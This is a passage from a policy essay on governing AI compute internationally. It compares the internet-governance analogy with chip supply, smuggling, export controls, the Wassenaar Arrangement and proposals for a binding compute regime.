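At another session of the 2025 forum, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy at Aarhus University, said there was "no need to reinvent the wheel". He argued that AI "is just using the Internet", so AI governance could build on the forum's twenty years of work. Sajid Rahman of ICANN's board agreed that a model for cooperation already existed, though he accepted that governing AI was outside ICANN's remit. Both speeches are in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #33 Building an International AI Cooperation Ecosystem* (2025).

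Kleinwächter's reason is weak, because banks also use the internet and nobody expects an internet forum to set their capital requirements. Rahman's point is mainly about who should take part, and it doesn't explain why a company that did take part would give anything up.

William Drake, a scholar of internet governance, said that a new technology does not by itself create a demand for international rules. States agreed on radio frequencies because their transmitters would otherwise interfere with one another, and on telephone standards because their networks had to connect. He could not clearly identify which parts of AI had a similar need. Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would "agree to limit themselves in some way". Andrew Campling, who works on internet standards, thought social media was a better comparison, since its few dominant companies join collaborative efforts only when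 they benefit. They could also prolong the talks until any agreement was out of date.

Speakers in 2025 credited Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, with saying that the internet and AI are "two different beasts". But the captions of the previous year's session, the Internet Governance Forum's *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024), attribute that phrase to the moderator, Luca Belli, and quote Cerf as saying that "AI and the Internet are not the same thing". Cerf meant that AI models are proprietary and work very differently from one another, so the common standards that made the internet useful might not suit them yet. By 2025 he was describing new protocols that let AI agents from different companies work together. That is the kind of need Drake was looking for, but it concerns how agents communicate and has little to do with how many chips anyone may use.

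### Five tests of the resemblance

The second premise can hold for one task and fail for another. The table compares the four tasks on five points.

| | Compute access | Compute restraint | Model registers | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a party gain when others take part? | Borrowers do, lenders hardly | Yes, but it may gain more by defecting | A little | Yes for shared methods, less for early access |
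| How many parties matter? | One lender can start | Every developer near the frontier | The developers whose models people buy | A few institutes and the leading developers |
| Can others see a breach? | Yes, because the hours don't arrive | Often too late | A missing entry, but seldom a false one | A refusal, but seldom a weakened model |
| Does one party's use leave less for others? | Yes | Yes, and a rival can take up what a pausing developer gives up | No | Only staff and machine time |
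| How far does national security enter? | Over who may borrow | Heavily | Over methods and security details | Heavily for hacking and weapons |

Sandrine Elmi Hersi of the French telecoms regulator ARCEP suggested in 2025 that fair terms for connecting networks might serve as a model for terms on AI. ARCEP was also studying how to keep access to computing resources open. But two networks connect because each has customers whom the other's customers want to reach. A university in Nairobi that asks for computing time has nothing comparable to offer the hardware's owner. In an AI race, each promise to pause can even make the other participants more tempted to break theirs, because a defector would then have fewer competitors.

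AI has far fewer important parties than the internet's 70,000 networks, which should make agreement easier. However, routing security improves a little with each network that checks routes, while a single developer can cause a pause to fail. Checking routes would provide most of its benefit if 95 per cent of the world's traffic passed through networks that did it. But if six developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all six would do so would be only about 74 per cent.

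Routing is also public. A false route does harm only if other networks receive it, so an offender can't hide it from everyone. A training run, by contrast, works just as well in private. Compute access is more like routing, because a borrower knows at once when promised hours are missing.

Unlike routes and technical standards, chips can run out, because two users cannot have the same chip at the same moment. This complicates restraint, and routing has no equivalent problem. Suppose a developer pauses and gives up 100,000 chips that it rents at an assumed $2.50 an hour each. Leaving them idle would cost their owner $182.5 million a month in rent, so the owner will look for another customer, who may be a rival developer. A pause among developers that rent their chips therefore requires either that the cloud companies also agree or that the developers keep paying for chips they don't use.

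Governments at war with each other still share a system of domain names and lose little by doing so, but they regard advanced chips as a source of military strength. A pool of compute open to every country would include countries to which the United States restricts chip sales, so Americans lending compute to the pool would probably insist on exclusions. Getting companies to hold back is harder still, because a government that believes it is in a race may want them to continue. A register of models can avoid most of the problem by listing only names and contacts.

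The internet analogy therefore works best for test methods and basic register entries, where each party gains when others adopt the same practice and has little reason to cheat. It works poorly for access, which depends on a lender's generosity, and worst for restraint.

### Why chips may be easier to govern than routes

In some respects AI compute should be easier to govern than the internet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. It names four properties that make compute a better target for rules than AI's other inputs, such as data and algorithms, which people can easily copy.

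- Outsiders can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- Owners can exclude people from it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user.
- Officials can count it. Chips have known speeds, so a regulator can work out roughly what a cluster could train.
- Few companies supply it. Even TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

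The last property matters most for a forum. Any network with an ordinary router can generate false route announcements itself, so nobody can withhold them. A developer training a frontier model, however, needs tens of thousands of chips that it cannot make, and its suppliers can refuse to provide them.

Sastry and colleagues noted that some owners might hide a data centre underground. They also warned that better algorithms, training spread over many sites, and smuggling could weaken controls on compute. All three problems have become more pressing since then.

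### Efficiency, distributed training and smuggling

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a forum set a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the cap was set. The forum would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and its members would have to renegotiate it each time.

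Distributed training spreads one run across several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. The same paper says large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that regulators must design their rules to catch distributed runs.

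The run of 10²⁶ operations discussed earlier would take 30,000 H100s about 96 days. At a single site, those chips would draw about 38 megawatts. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each would draw 1.3 megawatts apiece and be much less conspicuous. If slower communication between the sites cut the speed by 30 per cent, the run would take about 137 days. The developer would be harder to find but would still need 30,000 chips. This is why Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that export controls remain relevant even as detection gets harder.

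Restrictions on using finished models have a similar weakness. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), many small deployments may together use as much compute as one frontier deployment without any of them being large enough to be noticed. The paper describes this as the hardest case for industry self-regulation.

Milton Mueller, another scholar of internet governance, objects to the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes his view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over computers in general. His objection overstates the difficulty today, because ordinary office computers cannot replace tens of thousands of specialised chips. It will become more persuasive if distributed methods improve.

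Smuggling directly weakens control of supply. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, less than half of its median estimate of the total. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

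Smuggling on this scale does more damage to a training cap than to export controls. The controls can still slow China down if they keep out most of the chips it would otherwise buy. A training cap fails if one developer secretly gathers 30,000 H100s, less than 5 per cent of the median estimate of what smugglers have already delivered.

Supply is still concentrated. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks fast memory. Google's own chips compete more strongly with Nvidia's, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI). Google already owns more compute than anyone else, so controlling Nvidia's chip sales would do little to restrain Google.

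### Levers outside the forum

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes authorising chips over 5G networks, notes that these controls govern sales and don't verify where the chips end up. On 1 October 2026 American officials arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In such cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

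Chips that report their location could shorten that delay. Nvidia has built software for this, and a US House committee passed a Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to the sources in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). But a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

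Export controls are a poor tool for a forum. Governments set them for their own purposes, and those purposes change. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Export controls also don't stop American developers, who train most of the frontier models, from buying chips at home.

Cloud contracts do apply to the American developers that rent their machines. A cloud company could check who its customers are, report very large jobs and reserve the right to stop them. A developer could evade this by splitting a run of 10²⁶ operations among four cloud companies, each of which would see only a quarter. To detect this, the companies would have to pool their reports, but they would hesitate to tell rivals about their customers. A 2023 executive order required American companies to report large clusters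 to the government, which could have combined the information, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Governments can use procurement to influence AI without creating a new institution. Pisanty noted that they already have rules against buying discriminatory or harmful systems and could apply them to AI. Buyers have less influence over a model that a developer keeps for its own research, because the developer isn't selling it.

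Insurance has given governments leverage over shipping, because a tanker needs proof of liability cover to enter most ports and a group of mutual insurers covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In December 2022 the G7 countries used this dependence by forbidding their companies to insure cargoes of Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel. Russia responded by assembling a fleet of older tankers with obscure insurers. AI developers depend less on insurers than shipowners do, because they generally need no insurance certificate to train a model and the largest can cover many losses themselves. Insurers also have little data from which to price a catastrophe, and losses from the worst catastrophes would exceed their capital. Insurers could more easily ask for testing before they cover ordinary losses, such as a customer's claim over a faulty AI service.

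### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows how governments can give legal force to what a non-binding forum agrees. Its 42 member states coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It began in 1996 as a looser successor to CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War committee, in which any member could veto another's sensitive exports.

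The members' experts meet during the year to propose changes to two lists of controlled goods, and a yearly meeting approves them by consensus. The lists give companies and customs officers the common definition they need, but have no legal force of their own. Each government writes them into its own law, and the EU does so through a regulation that applies in all its countries. An exporter that sells a listed machine without a licence can then be prosecuted and punished under national law.

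Each government still decides for itself whether to grant a licence. If one member refuses a sale, another may approve it. For sensitive dual-use goods, the approving government only has to tell the other members, normally within 60 days. A company in the first country can therefore lose the order while the buyer still gets the machine.

National laws can also diverge for years. In December 2013 the members agreed to control exports of certain tools for breaking into computers. The EU put the change into law about a year later. American officials proposed a rule in 2015, but security researchers objected that it would cover ordinary work, such as reporting a flaw to a colleague abroad. The United States renegotiated part of the wording, and its rule took effect only in March 2022. Italy, where the control was already in force, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in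 2015 and withdrew it the next year.

Wassenaar's consensus rule became a more serious problem after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began blocking new controls. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and others responded by adopting similar controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment under their own laws. In 2024 the United States offered licence exemptions to countries whose controls matched its own, so adopting them brought a commercial benefit. These governments could still use Wassenaar's technical work, but they had to act on it without Russia. China has never been a member, and the American chip controls of 2022 did not come from Wassenaar.

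The members have also had to keep raising the speed above which a computer needs a licence. It rose roughly ninetyfold between 2006 and the early 2020s, because machines that were once exceptional became ordinary. Governments that wrote a compute threshold into law would similarly need to revise it regularly.

A compute forum could borrow the Wassenaar Arrangement's division of labour. It could draft the fields of a model register or a standard way to count training compute, and governments could then require developers to use either. But Wassenaar's members are states, and companies and civil society groups influence it mainly by lobbying their own governments. Its members also mostly restrict what other countries may buy, whereas compute restraint would require them to restrict their own leading companies, which is much harder to ask of them.

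### Binding regimes and who would join

Researchers have proposed many stronger institutions for AI. Natorski cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed plans for compute. It calls for an enforceable "Compute Pause Button" to stop training that uses more than a set amount of compute.

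The plan has three parts. Governments would first set rules on who may make, buy and use advanced chips, and how many. They would then try to prevent violations through licences, customer checks and perhaps chips designed not to exceed a limit, and punish violations with fines and seizures. Finally, inspectors would verify compliance by auditing the supply chain and computing logs. An expert panel would revise the limit as algorithms improved, using tests of how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

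Al Ramiah and colleagues model their plan partly on Wassenaar and the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They admit that several of their mechanisms, especially those built into hardware, are not ready, and they do not assume that governments have the will to adopt the plan.

Drake thought governments plainly lacked it. He noted in 2025 that the Group of 77 and China wanted binding commitments from the UN's work on AI, and asked what agreement anyone could seriously begin to negotiate. He said multilateral regulation was "impossible to contemplate in the Trump era", at least from North America, and he was unsure what China would sign.

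The nuclear precedent gives supporters of a treaty some hope. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promised help with civilian nuclear power. A compute treaty could likewise offer machine time to countries that accepted limits on training. However, the nuclear bargain mainly kept new states from acquiring weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals. A similar bargain on compute might prevent new frontier developers from emerging while leaving the United States and China free to continue. The offer of machine time would not induce either country to accept limits, because they already have most of it.

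A smaller group of countries could start without the rest. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control most of the steps in making advanced AI chips, so their laws could reach nearly every large buyer, including the American developers. Huawei's output over the next few years would be too small to replace what these countries could withhold. This depends on the United States, whose companies would bear most of the cost and whose government has rejected a slowdown.
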